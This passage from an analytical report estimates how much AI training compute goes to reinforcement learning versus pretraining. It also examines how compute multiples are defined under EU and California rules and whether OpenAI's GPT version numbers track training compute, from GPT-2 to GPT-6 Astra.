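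For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI multiplied 90 training steps by 64 problems per step, 8 attempts per problem and about 10,000 tokens per attempt, which gives about 460 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training the 14-billion-parameter model on them took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of pretraining compute. Epoch AI read the average attempt length off a graph, but even if attempts were ten times as long, the share would stay below 0.1%.

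These two models are poor guides to o1 because they could start from skills that a frontier developer has to produce for the first time. Before reinforcement learning, Nvidia's model learned from reasoning text written by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft's learned from reasoning text written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Still, the two models show that high scores alone are not evidence of a large amount of reasoning training.

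In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending on the reinforcement-learning stage was "small for all players", and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. At the price of DeepSeek-V3, about $6 million for 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, $1 million would buy 5 × 10²³ FLOP and $0.1 million would buy 5 × 10²² FLOP. With 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining, r would be 0.05 or 0.005. Epoch AI was unsure whether Amodei had particular models in mind, and he could only guess at what other companies spent. Patel and Kourabi agreed in June 2025 that spending on reinforcement learning was still generally small compared with pretraining.

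Epoch AI thinks that o1 is probably larger than R1, because it costs more to run. A larger model needs more operations for each token in both phases, so size mostly cancels out of r, which depends on how many tokens the model processes in each phase. OpenAI may have run reinforcement learning for much longer than DeepSeek did, or it may have needed less because it had worked on the method for longer.

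If o1's share was between 1% and 10%, o3's total compute was between 1.1 and 1.8 times o1's. DeepSeek's 5% gives about 1.4 times, and even Epoch AI's original 20% gives only 2.5 times, so the broad conclusion holds whichever estimate of R1 is right.

### Larger shares in 2026

By 2026, some developers were using far more reinforcement learning relative to pretraining than before. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, trained Composer 1.5 from the same pretrained model as its predecessor but with 20 times as much reinforcement learning, according to *Introducing Composer 1.5*, Plushcap's summary of the company's announcement. Digital Applied, a consultancy, adds that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model had.

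With the formula, those two facts give a lower bound on the total multiple. If nearly all the post-training was reinforcement learning, then 20r is greater than 1, so Composer 1 had an r of more than 0.05 and the total multiple is at least 2 / 1.05, or about 1.9. If post-training used three times as much compute as pretraining, the total multiple would be about 3.5. A twentyfold increase in reinforcement learning could mean only a rough doubling of total compute, even for a model with more post-training than pretraining.

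Cursor states in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that 85% of this later model's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, a base model from Moonshot. The remaining 15% went into the base, so the training on top of it took about 5.7 times as much compute. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that Cursor continued pretraining on a large amount of code before using reinforcement learning, so 5.7 is an upper limit on r.

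In the same announcement, Cursor says it is training a new model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using "10x more total compute". This claim has a clearer scope than OpenAI's, because "total" rules out a multiple that applies only to reinforcement learning. It is unclear whether the baseline includes Moonshot's pretraining. If it does not, the new model will use 8.5 times the full compute behind Composer 2.5, rather than ten, because later training made up 85% of that compute. Choosing the wrong baseline therefore causes a much smaller error here than it would for o1.

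DeepSeek's newer method makes r harder to define. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and coding, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The company then trained a single model to imitate the experts, a step called distillation. An analyst who counted only the final model's own training would include the distillation but miss the reinforcement learning that produced the experts. Counting the experts' training as well gives a larger r for the same released model.

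Developers may also count different parts of a single reinforcement-learning run. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) divides reinforcement-learning compute into generating attempts, updating the model and running any other models that score the attempts, and recommends that papers report this breakdown along with the total. Without it, two developers could do identical training but publish different shares for reinforcement learning because one counts only the updates. Epoch AI notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows which of these parts the o3 chart includes.

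### Why tenfold steps cannot continue for long

Early increases in reasoning training were cheap because there was so little of it. Take a model with r = 0.05, and count its pretraining as 1 unit of compute. Its total is 1.05 units. Three tenfold increases in reasoning training change the total as follows:

| Reasoning training | Total compute | Increase in the total from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
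| 0.05 | 1.05 | – |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4× |
| 5 | 6 | 4× |
| 50 | 51 | 8.5× |

The first step costs less than 1.5 times as much as the original model. By the third step, the developer has to pay for nearly the full tenfold increase, which it can do only as fast as it can get more chips and money. The developer may also run short of suitable problems, since training requires many varied, difficult tasks with checkable answers.

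In 2025, Epoch AI forecast when reasoning training would reach this limit. The compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, while the step from o1 to o3 suggested that reasoning training could grow tenfold every three to five months. At tenfold every four months, reasoning training grows a thousandfold in a year, so the ratio between the two shrinks by a factor of 250. Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that R1's reasoning training used 6 × 10²³. From that starting point, reasoning training would catch up in about 11 months. Epoch AI therefore expected convergence "perhaps within a year", or by 2026, after which reasoning training would grow only as fast as total compute.

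The lower figure for R1-Zero would delay this only slightly, because reasoning training is growing so fast that a tenfold error in the starting point matters little. Starting from 6.2 × 10²² FLOP, it would take about 16 months to catch up with the largest runs, which keep growing in the meantime.

The forecast has held up fairly well, though the evidence is uneven. A chart xAI showed with Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the model's reinforcement learning had used as much compute as its pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. Cursor's later training has since used far more compute than its base model's pretraining. But Epoch AI's forecast was about matching the largest training runs in the world, and a company can exceed the pretraining compute of a modest base model long before that. Moonshot's earlier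 Kimi K2, for example, took only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Magic's count.

It is less clear how far r will rise once it reaches 1. Two studies of how best to divide a fixed budget reached different results for large budgets. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested small language models, the smallest with 20 million parameters, and found that the best share for pretraining fell as the budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) used a simplified mathematical model of training and found that the best share for reinforcement learning first rose and then fell, with pretraining always the largest phase.

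Neither result is a safe guide to frontier models. Cursor's 85% is not a safe guide either, because Cursor started from a base model that Moonshot had already pretrained. A developer that has to pay for both phases may divide its compute between them very differently.

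## Does the multiple describe one training run, a cluster or the whole development effort?

When a developer announces ten times as much compute, "compute" may mean the number of operations in the final training run, a cluster's capacity in operations per second, or spending, usually on a year of renting or running chips. In its broadest sense, it means all research computing, including small experiments and abandoned runs as well as the final one. To estimate a model's training compute, analysts need a multiple of the final run.

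These quantities can grow at different rates at the same company in the same year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives figures for OpenAI in 2025. The power capacity of the data centres OpenAI rents rose 3.2-fold, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that computing speed rose just over fourfold, from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100 chips to 1.7 million, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year, about 2.5 times as much as in 2024. All three figures include the chips that answer users' questions, and none measures the size of a training run.

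Spending is a poor measure of operations because prices change. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly triple its 2025 budget. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. With prices 30% higher, three times the money would rent only 2.3 times as many hours on the same chips.

### From a faster cluster to a larger run

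The multiple for a training run depends on three ratios:

run multiple = ratio of peak speeds × ratio of durations × ratio of utilisations

The peak speed depends on the number format. Chips can represent each number with 16 bits or, less precisely, with 8, and many chips perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The European Commission and Epoch AI both count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

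Suppose a developer builds a cluster with ten times the 16-bit speed of its old one. Here are two runs that it could do on the new cluster:

| | Old run | Short 16-bit run | Long 8-bit run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed in the format used (FLOP per second) | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Duration | 90 days | 60 days | 120 days |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
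| Multiple of the old run | 1 | 5 | 20 |

A developer could also compare the new cluster's 8-bit speed with the old one's 16-bit speed and call the new cluster twenty times as fast. An analyst who then doubled that figure to allow for 8-bit training would count the same gain twice. Differences in duration or utilisation alone could easily account for the gap between the multiples of 10 and 15 that Musk gave for Grok 3.

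The calculation also holds only if one run occupies the whole cluster. Developers often divide a cluster between training, experiments and serving users, or rent it out. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, to its competitor Anthropic. After such a deal, readers can't infer the size of xAI's next model from the size of the cluster.

### Microsoft's shark, orca and whale

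Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave the best-known comparison of clusters at the company's Build conference in May 2024. To show how the supercomputers Microsoft builds for OpenAI had grown, he compared the system that trained GPT-3 to a shark, the one that trained GPT-4 to an orca, and the one Microsoft had just deployed to a whale.

Scott compared three machines, not training runs, and he gave no multiple for OpenAI's next model. Readers can't infer one from the animals' weights either. An orca weighs perhaps five times as much as a great white shark, but GPT-4 took about 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3 if Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is right. The step from orca to whale is even vaguer, since a humpback weighs several times as much as an orca and a blue whale more than twenty times as much. The talk is good evidence that OpenAI had a much larger machine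 in 2024, but not of how many operations it would use to train any model.

### How much of OpenAI's spending went on final runs

Epoch AI has estimated how OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 was divided. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models). The reported figure for research compute was $1 billion, but OpenAI was spreading that cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. It then combined research with training, because outsiders do not know how OpenAI separates them, for a total of about $5 billion in research and development.

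Epoch AI next estimated the cost of the final training runs behind the models that OpenAI released or announced from about spring 2024 to spring 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days of training and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the three low values gives $130 million, and the three high values give $1.2 billion. The likely range is narrower, because the three values are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction.

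For the other models, Epoch AI first estimated the number of operations, then converted it to dollars. Its estimate for GPT-4o was 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $90 million. For o1 and OpenAI's other early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took 1% to 30% as much compute as the base model.

Even with the high estimate for every model, the final runs would have cost only about $2 billion in total. Most of the $5 billion therefore went on other work, such as scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research. The spending figures are uncertain because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter. But the conclusion does not depend much on Epoch AI's accounting assumption. Without the doubling, research and development would come to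 $4 billion, and final runs would reach half of that only if every high estimate were right.

As at OpenAI, final training runs made up a minority of research and development spending at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI found this by comparing the estimated cost of their published models with the spending they disclosed when they listed on the stock market in January 2026.

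Financial reports can use the word "training" for the whole development effort, not just the final run. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025, and Epoch AI takes the figure to cover all of Anthropic's research and development compute. If a developer's final run takes a tenth of such a budget, the developer can triple the run without spending more by doing fewer experiments. It can also spend more on developing a model than it spent on the previous one and still do a smaller final run, as may have happened with GPT-5.

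### Computation that is hard to assign to one model

Even if a claim is clearly about the final run, it can be hard to decide which operations count as part of that run. Synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, often raises this problem. Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A larger model, with 450 billion active parameters, wrote 2 trillion of those tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, writing them took another 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so including it doubles the total. If the larger model instead wrote 10 trillion tokens and the developer kept only the best fifth, the writing took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as the training.

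Developing a distilled model also takes the compute used to train the larger model it learns from. Counting all of that compute toward each small model would count the same operations repeatedly when several learn from the same larger model. Leaving it out makes the small models seem to have taken very little compute to train, as with DistilBERT.

A reused base model is a simpler case, because the new model starts from its parameters. Epoch AI includes the base model's pretraining in the total and records fine-tuning separately. A developer may prefer to count only the compute it added. For Apertus 1.5, that gives 0.13 times the original model's compute, compared with 1.13 times when the base model's pretraining is included.

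Abandoned runs are the reverse case, because the developer paid for operations that may have left nothing in the released model. If engineers restart from scratch after a failure, only their experience carries over. If they resume from a copy saved before the failure, the released model builds on the operations up to that copy.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model, and allowing exclusions only under clear criteria. It also warns that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified old one. Much of its guidance is based on limited data and informal conversations with company employees, because developers publish so little.

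### What counts under European law

The Commission had to settle these cases because the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to "cumulative" training compute. Its answers are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

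| Computation | Does it count towards the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a base model whose parameters the developer reuses or merges | Yes |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | No |
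| Training reward models, which score a model's answers | No |
| Testing the finished model | No |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | No |

The Commission leaves out exploratory research because it improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". An abandoned pretraining run seems to fall under the same exception, unless the developer reuses its parameters.

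Under these rules, generating synthetic data can add more compute to the total than training does. The 30-billion-parameter model in the example above took 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, far below the threshold. Generating its synthetic data took another 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which brings the cumulative total to 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold. If the synthetic data were publicly accessible, the compute used to generate it wouldn't count, and the total would be 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

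The Commission also uses a compute multiple to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the legal duties of a provider. This normally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Composer 2.5 would far exceed that threshold, since Cursor says its own training used 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot's training of the base model.

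If the modifying company does not know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. A company that used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify a model with systemic risk would exceed the fixed limit of about 3.3 × 10²⁴. But if it could show that the original took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, the limit would rise to 7 × 10²⁴ and the company would be below it. A relative compute claim by the original developer could therefore affect another company's legal duties if it made such an estimate possible.

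The one-third rule does not apply to a developer that builds on its own model. The Commission treats everything the developer does after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o's base, as SemiAnalysis reports, then on this reading o1 and o3 would be stages of one model, and the "order of magnitude" between them would compare a later stage with an earlier one.

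The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, describes postponed deadlines for high-risk AI systems. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

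Developers whose models reach the threshold have to give the European Commission an estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and explain how they made it. According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they submit the estimate through a platform that keeps documents confidential, so outside analysts do not see it.

### California's definition

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the statute's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". Both integer and floating-point operations count, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by changing the number format.

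The definition does not mention synthetic data, distillation or abandoned runs. Since it only lists what the total "shall include", a court or regulator could decide that some of these count toward the total. Legislators dropped an earlier plan to let the state's Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers. The state's technology department will instead recommend changes to the legislature every year, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

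### Four multiples for one model

Suppose a developer trained its old model with 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For the new one, it starts from the old model's parameters, then spends 4.4 × 10²⁵ on further pretraining and 2.2 × 10²⁵ on reasoning training. A separate model writes private synthetic data, using another 2.2 × 10²⁵. Experiments and an abandoned run take 1.1 × 10²⁶. Each row of the table adds something to the one above it:

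| What is counted | Total (FLOP) | Multiple of the old model |
|---|---|---|
| New training only | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 3 |
| Plus the old model's training, as in SB 53's text | 8.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 |
| Plus synthetic data, as in the Commission's guidelines | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 5 |
| Plus experiments and the abandoned run | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 10 |

The developer could defend any of these multiples, and the choice has legal consequences. The new model used 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below California's threshold, but the total is above it if the compute used to generate synthetic data counts.

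The tenfold figure is the least useful for estimating the new model's training compute, because it compares the whole new project with a single training run for the old model. Developing the old model also involved experiments and failures. If that whole project took 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the new project took only twice as much, not counting the training it inherited.

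## Can a multiple be read from OpenAI's version numbers?

OpenAI has not published a training compute figure for any numbered GPT model since GPT-3, and it rarely states a multiple. Some analysts infer a multiple from the model's name instead. By convention, each whole number in the GPT series stands for about 100 times the training compute of the one before. Half a step stands for about ten times, because two tenfold increases multiply to 100.

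### Where the convention comes from

In a video OpenAI released in April 2025 about the training of GPT-4.5, one of the speakers described a convention of "each major number of GPT as a 100x increment". The speakers were OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and three people who worked on the model. *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), a written account of the video, names the three as Alex Paino, Amin Tootoonchian and Daniel Selsam. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, wrote on the day of GPT-4.5's release that each 0.5 in the version number is roughly ten times the pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also describes OpenAI's past practice as about a 100-fold increase per whole generation.

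Karpathy's rule covers only pretraining, while Epoch AI's covers all training. The difference hardly matters for the early models, because their pretraining typically took about 100 times as much compute as the training that followed.

The convention can be tested on two whole steps:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 10²¹ | – |
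| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | about 310 |
| GPT-4 | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ | about 67 |

Only the GPT-3 figure is firm. The GPT-2 figure comes from *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. The article equates a run of 10²⁷ FLOP with a million repeats of GPT-2's training, and the million is a round number. If GPT-2 actually took 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, GPT-3 took about 160 times as much.

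Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training compute, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from hardware and training time. According to leaked data that Transformer cites, OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100's peak 16-bit speed is 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the estimate implies that the chips averaged 31 to 35% of their peak. At 50%, they would have performed about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time, about 100 times GPT-3's training compute.

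Up to GPT-4, the convention was right to within a factor of about three. That is a decent record for a rule of thumb, but it covers only two steps, and people could have chosen the number 100 after seeing both.

### OpenAI's statements about GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The closing section of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) begins with a general remark: "With every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities." This sentence gives no multiple for GPT-4.5 and names no earlier model, but a reader who knows the convention will take it to mean that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute. Elsewhere, OpenAI attributes the model to more compute and data "along with architecture and optimization innovations", so raw operations were only part of the improvement.

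The original system card for GPT-4.5 did contain a number. In one sentence, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model and that it improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency" by more than ten times. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, points out that the updated card in the launch post no longer contained the first claim, so OpenAI withdrew at least part of the sentence on the day it appeared. Even the original sentence was a poor basis for a FLOP estimate, because a model can be ten times as efficient without using any more operations.

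The staff discussion two months later is better evidence. Paino said the team set out to make a model ten times smarter than GPT-4, and felt it had succeeded in terms of the effective compute that went in. Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, described "aiming for another 10x jump" and said the team had to train across several clusters because no single one had enough compute.

If Paino's tenfold increase was in effective compute and better methods supplied a factor of two, training GPT-4.5 took only five times as many operations as training GPT-4, or about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Tootoonchian, however, was talking about machines, which suggests that a large part of the jump came from hardware. Neither man said how many operations were used.

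### Three estimates for GPT-4.5

Outsiders can estimate GPT-4.5's compute from the convention, from its test scores, or from the chips OpenAI probably used:

| Basis of the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 10 |
| Test scores | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3 |
| Chips and time, at 40% utilisation | 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 6 to 27 |

The estimate from test scores is the lowest. Epoch AI fitted curves relating compute to scores for models whose compute it knew, then used them to estimate GPT-4.5's compute from its scores, a result it labels low-precision. When it tried the method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90% range for the error extended to a factor of five. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, the estimate is off by a factor of 3.3, which is larger than the average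 error but well within that range.

There are also reasons to expect this method to underestimate GPT-4.5's compute. The largest model in Epoch AI's published check took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so no one has tested the method on a model several times larger. The method also assumes that a model turns compute into test scores about as well as the reference models do. If a very large training run raised GPT-4.5's scores unusually little, the estimate would be too low. Transformer reports that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes that OpenAI itself thought it worse at coding than a smaller model from its competitor Anthropic.

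The third estimate uses the range of chips and training times behind Epoch AI's cost figures: 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. With an H100's 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the low end is

40,000 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

and the high end, calculated the same way, is 5.6 × 10²⁶. The middle of the range, on a logarithmic scale, is 2.6 × 10²⁶, or about 12 times GPT-4. At 30% utilisation the middle falls to 2.0 × 10²⁶, almost exactly what the convention predicts.

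Epoch AI considers the evidence on GPT-4.5's cluster and training time better than the direct evidence on the number of operations used to train it. It inferred the number of chips partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and thinks the run probably lasted from May to September 2024. If OpenAI trained across several clusters, as in Tootoonchian's account, Goodyear may not have held all the chips. Slower links between distant sites could also have lowered utilisation. Training in an 8-bit format, however, would have let each chip do more operations per second.

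Interconnects also arrives at ten, but by assuming that GPT-4.5 had five times GPT-4's parameters and twice its training data. It acknowledges that it has no released numbers to work from. Its other figures suggest a smaller multiple. It puts the active parameters at about 200 billion for GPT-4 and 600 billion for GPT-4.5, a factor of three. Only active parameters count toward training compute, so twice the data would make the multiple six, which would put GPT-4.5 at about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

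The choice of baseline is another source of error, because "GPT-4" could mean the original 2023 model or one of its successors. Epoch AI estimates 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 Turbo and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4o. OpenAI named GPT-4 as the baseline in its system card, but the tables in the launch post for GPT-4.5 compare it with GPT-4o. Ten times GPT-4o would be 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is nearly twice the usual figure but still within the range estimated from chips and training time.

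The combined evidence makes a raw multiple of about 5 to 15 most likely for GPT-4.5, with 10 a reasonable central guess. That guess is based on the hardware and Tootoonchian's remark. An analyst who had only the name could not have told a multiple of 10 from one of 3.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Under the convention, GPT-5 should have taken 100 times GPT-4's compute, about 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but OpenAI didn't have enough chips. According to Transformer, You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. He estimated that a hundredfold step would require 800,000 H100s running for months, and OpenAI also needed chips for experiments and for answering users' questions.

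Epoch AI makes the stronger argument that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5. It thinks reasoning training had made large pretraining runs a worse use of money. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold and still get the same performance. In its illustration, a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. The saving depends on the test, and Epoch AI based its estimate on limited data.

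This explains how a model trained with less compute could beat GPT-4.5, but OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself to get an even better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time, because reasoning training is slower and more expensive with a larger model and would have required more experiments and more good training problems. OpenAI was also under pressure to release soon, since Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023.

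Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5's training compute is about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 2.4 times GPT-4's. Epoch AI guessed from GPT-5's price and speed that it is a medium-sized model with about 100 billion active parameters, and assumed 30 to 100 trillion training tokens, in line with other recent models. At six operations per parameter per token, pretraining would take between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, before any reasoning training. Pretraining on 60 trillion tokens, plus reasoning training that used 40% as much compute, would give the median estimate.

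How confidently we can say that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 depends on which estimate of GPT-4.5 is right. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, GPT-5 used about a quarter as much as GPT-4.5. If the estimate from test scores is right, GPT-5 used nearly 80% as much, and the errors in the two models' estimates are far too large to tell which used more. The score-based estimate is the weakest of the three, so Epoch AI's conclusion is probably correct. It could still be wrong if OpenAI did a very long round of reasoning training. To match even the low end of the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5, a GPT-5 with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining would have needed about 2.4 times as much compute for reasoning training as for pretraining. With 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining, an equal amount of reasoning training would have been nearly enough.

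All of this concerns the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Those figures cover the whole company, including work on other models.

### The GPT-5 point releases

Applied literally, the convention means that each tenth of a version number multiplies compute by about 1.6, since ten such factors multiply to 100. GPT-5.5 would then have taken ten times GPT-5's compute, and GPT-5.6 about 16 times. OpenAI has said nothing to support this reading. It trained GPT-5.5 on Nvidia GB200 systems at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, according to CalcSnippets' *OpenAI's 10GW Compute Push Is the Kind of Infrastructure Story*, which summarizes an OpenAI update from April 2026. Without the number of chips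 or the length of the training run, readers can't calculate a multiple from this.

The baseline is also unclear. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that most of OpenAI's models are modifications of one another, and that the company keeps their family tree secret. A new version number may mean a new pretraining run, or more post-training on a base model that OpenAI already had. In the second case, the new compute could be a small fraction of the compute already used.

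### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that OpenAI could not keep expanding reasoning training at its recent pace for much more than a year, and that large new data centres would soon be ready. It acknowledged that the prediction could be wrong if good training data ran short.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later, on 3 September 2026. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but gives no compute multiple. OpenAI told journalists a little more. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that, according to the company, Astra came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra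 and Alignment*, Brockman called it the first run on more than 100,000 GPUs and declined to discuss the model's architecture. A Chinese news report, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), says that Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, said OpenAI used these chips for pretraining.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified the type of chip. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes him as writing "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". The article describes these as server racks, which must be a mistake. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million, but both the headline and OpenAI's own statements refer to 100,000 GPUs.

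A chip of this kind has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, two and a half times that of an H100. OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted. If 100,000 chips ran for 90 days at 30% utilisation, pretraining took

100,000 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If Astra's pretraining ran for 165 days at 40% utilization, it took 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations. Even the lower figure is slightly above the top of the hardware range for GPT-4.5. The run would have used no more than ten times GPT-4's compute only if it had ended after about a month. Epoch AI's forecast has therefore almost certainly come true, and "largest-ever training run" implies the same if OpenAI measured size in operations.

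You's forecast, which Transformer also reports, is harder to judge. He expected no pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of these chips would reach that total in about 116 days, so whether the forecast held depends on the dates of Astra's run, which are missing. Altman said on 12 March 2026 that OpenAI was training at Abilene what he hoped would be the best model in the world. *GPT 6*, an unofficial page that tracks news of the model, interprets this as a reference to GPT-6. But OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at the same site, so the remark does not reliably show when Astra's run took place.

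OpenAI has since disclosed more about its pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports measurements of how well the company's base models predict text, not of how much compute was used to train them.

### How much weight a version number can bear

The estimates now cover five steps in the series. For the last two, the table uses Epoch AI's median for GPT-5, and for GPT-6 it counts pretraining only:

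| Step | Multiple under the convention | Estimated multiple |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 100 | 160 to 310 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 100 | 67 to 100 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 10 | 3 to 27 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | 10 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 | 100 | 12 to 29 |

An analyst who relied on the convention for GPT-5 would have overestimated its compute about 40-fold. The error for GPT-6 depends on the starting point. Two whole steps up from GPT-4 give 2.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP, at least 150 times the hardware estimate. One step up from Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5 gives 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, only about 4 to 9 times that estimate. OpenAI could have reached the lower figure with a 165-day pretraining run in an 8-bit format, followed by reasoning training that used as much compute, but it has said nothing to suggest that it did all three.

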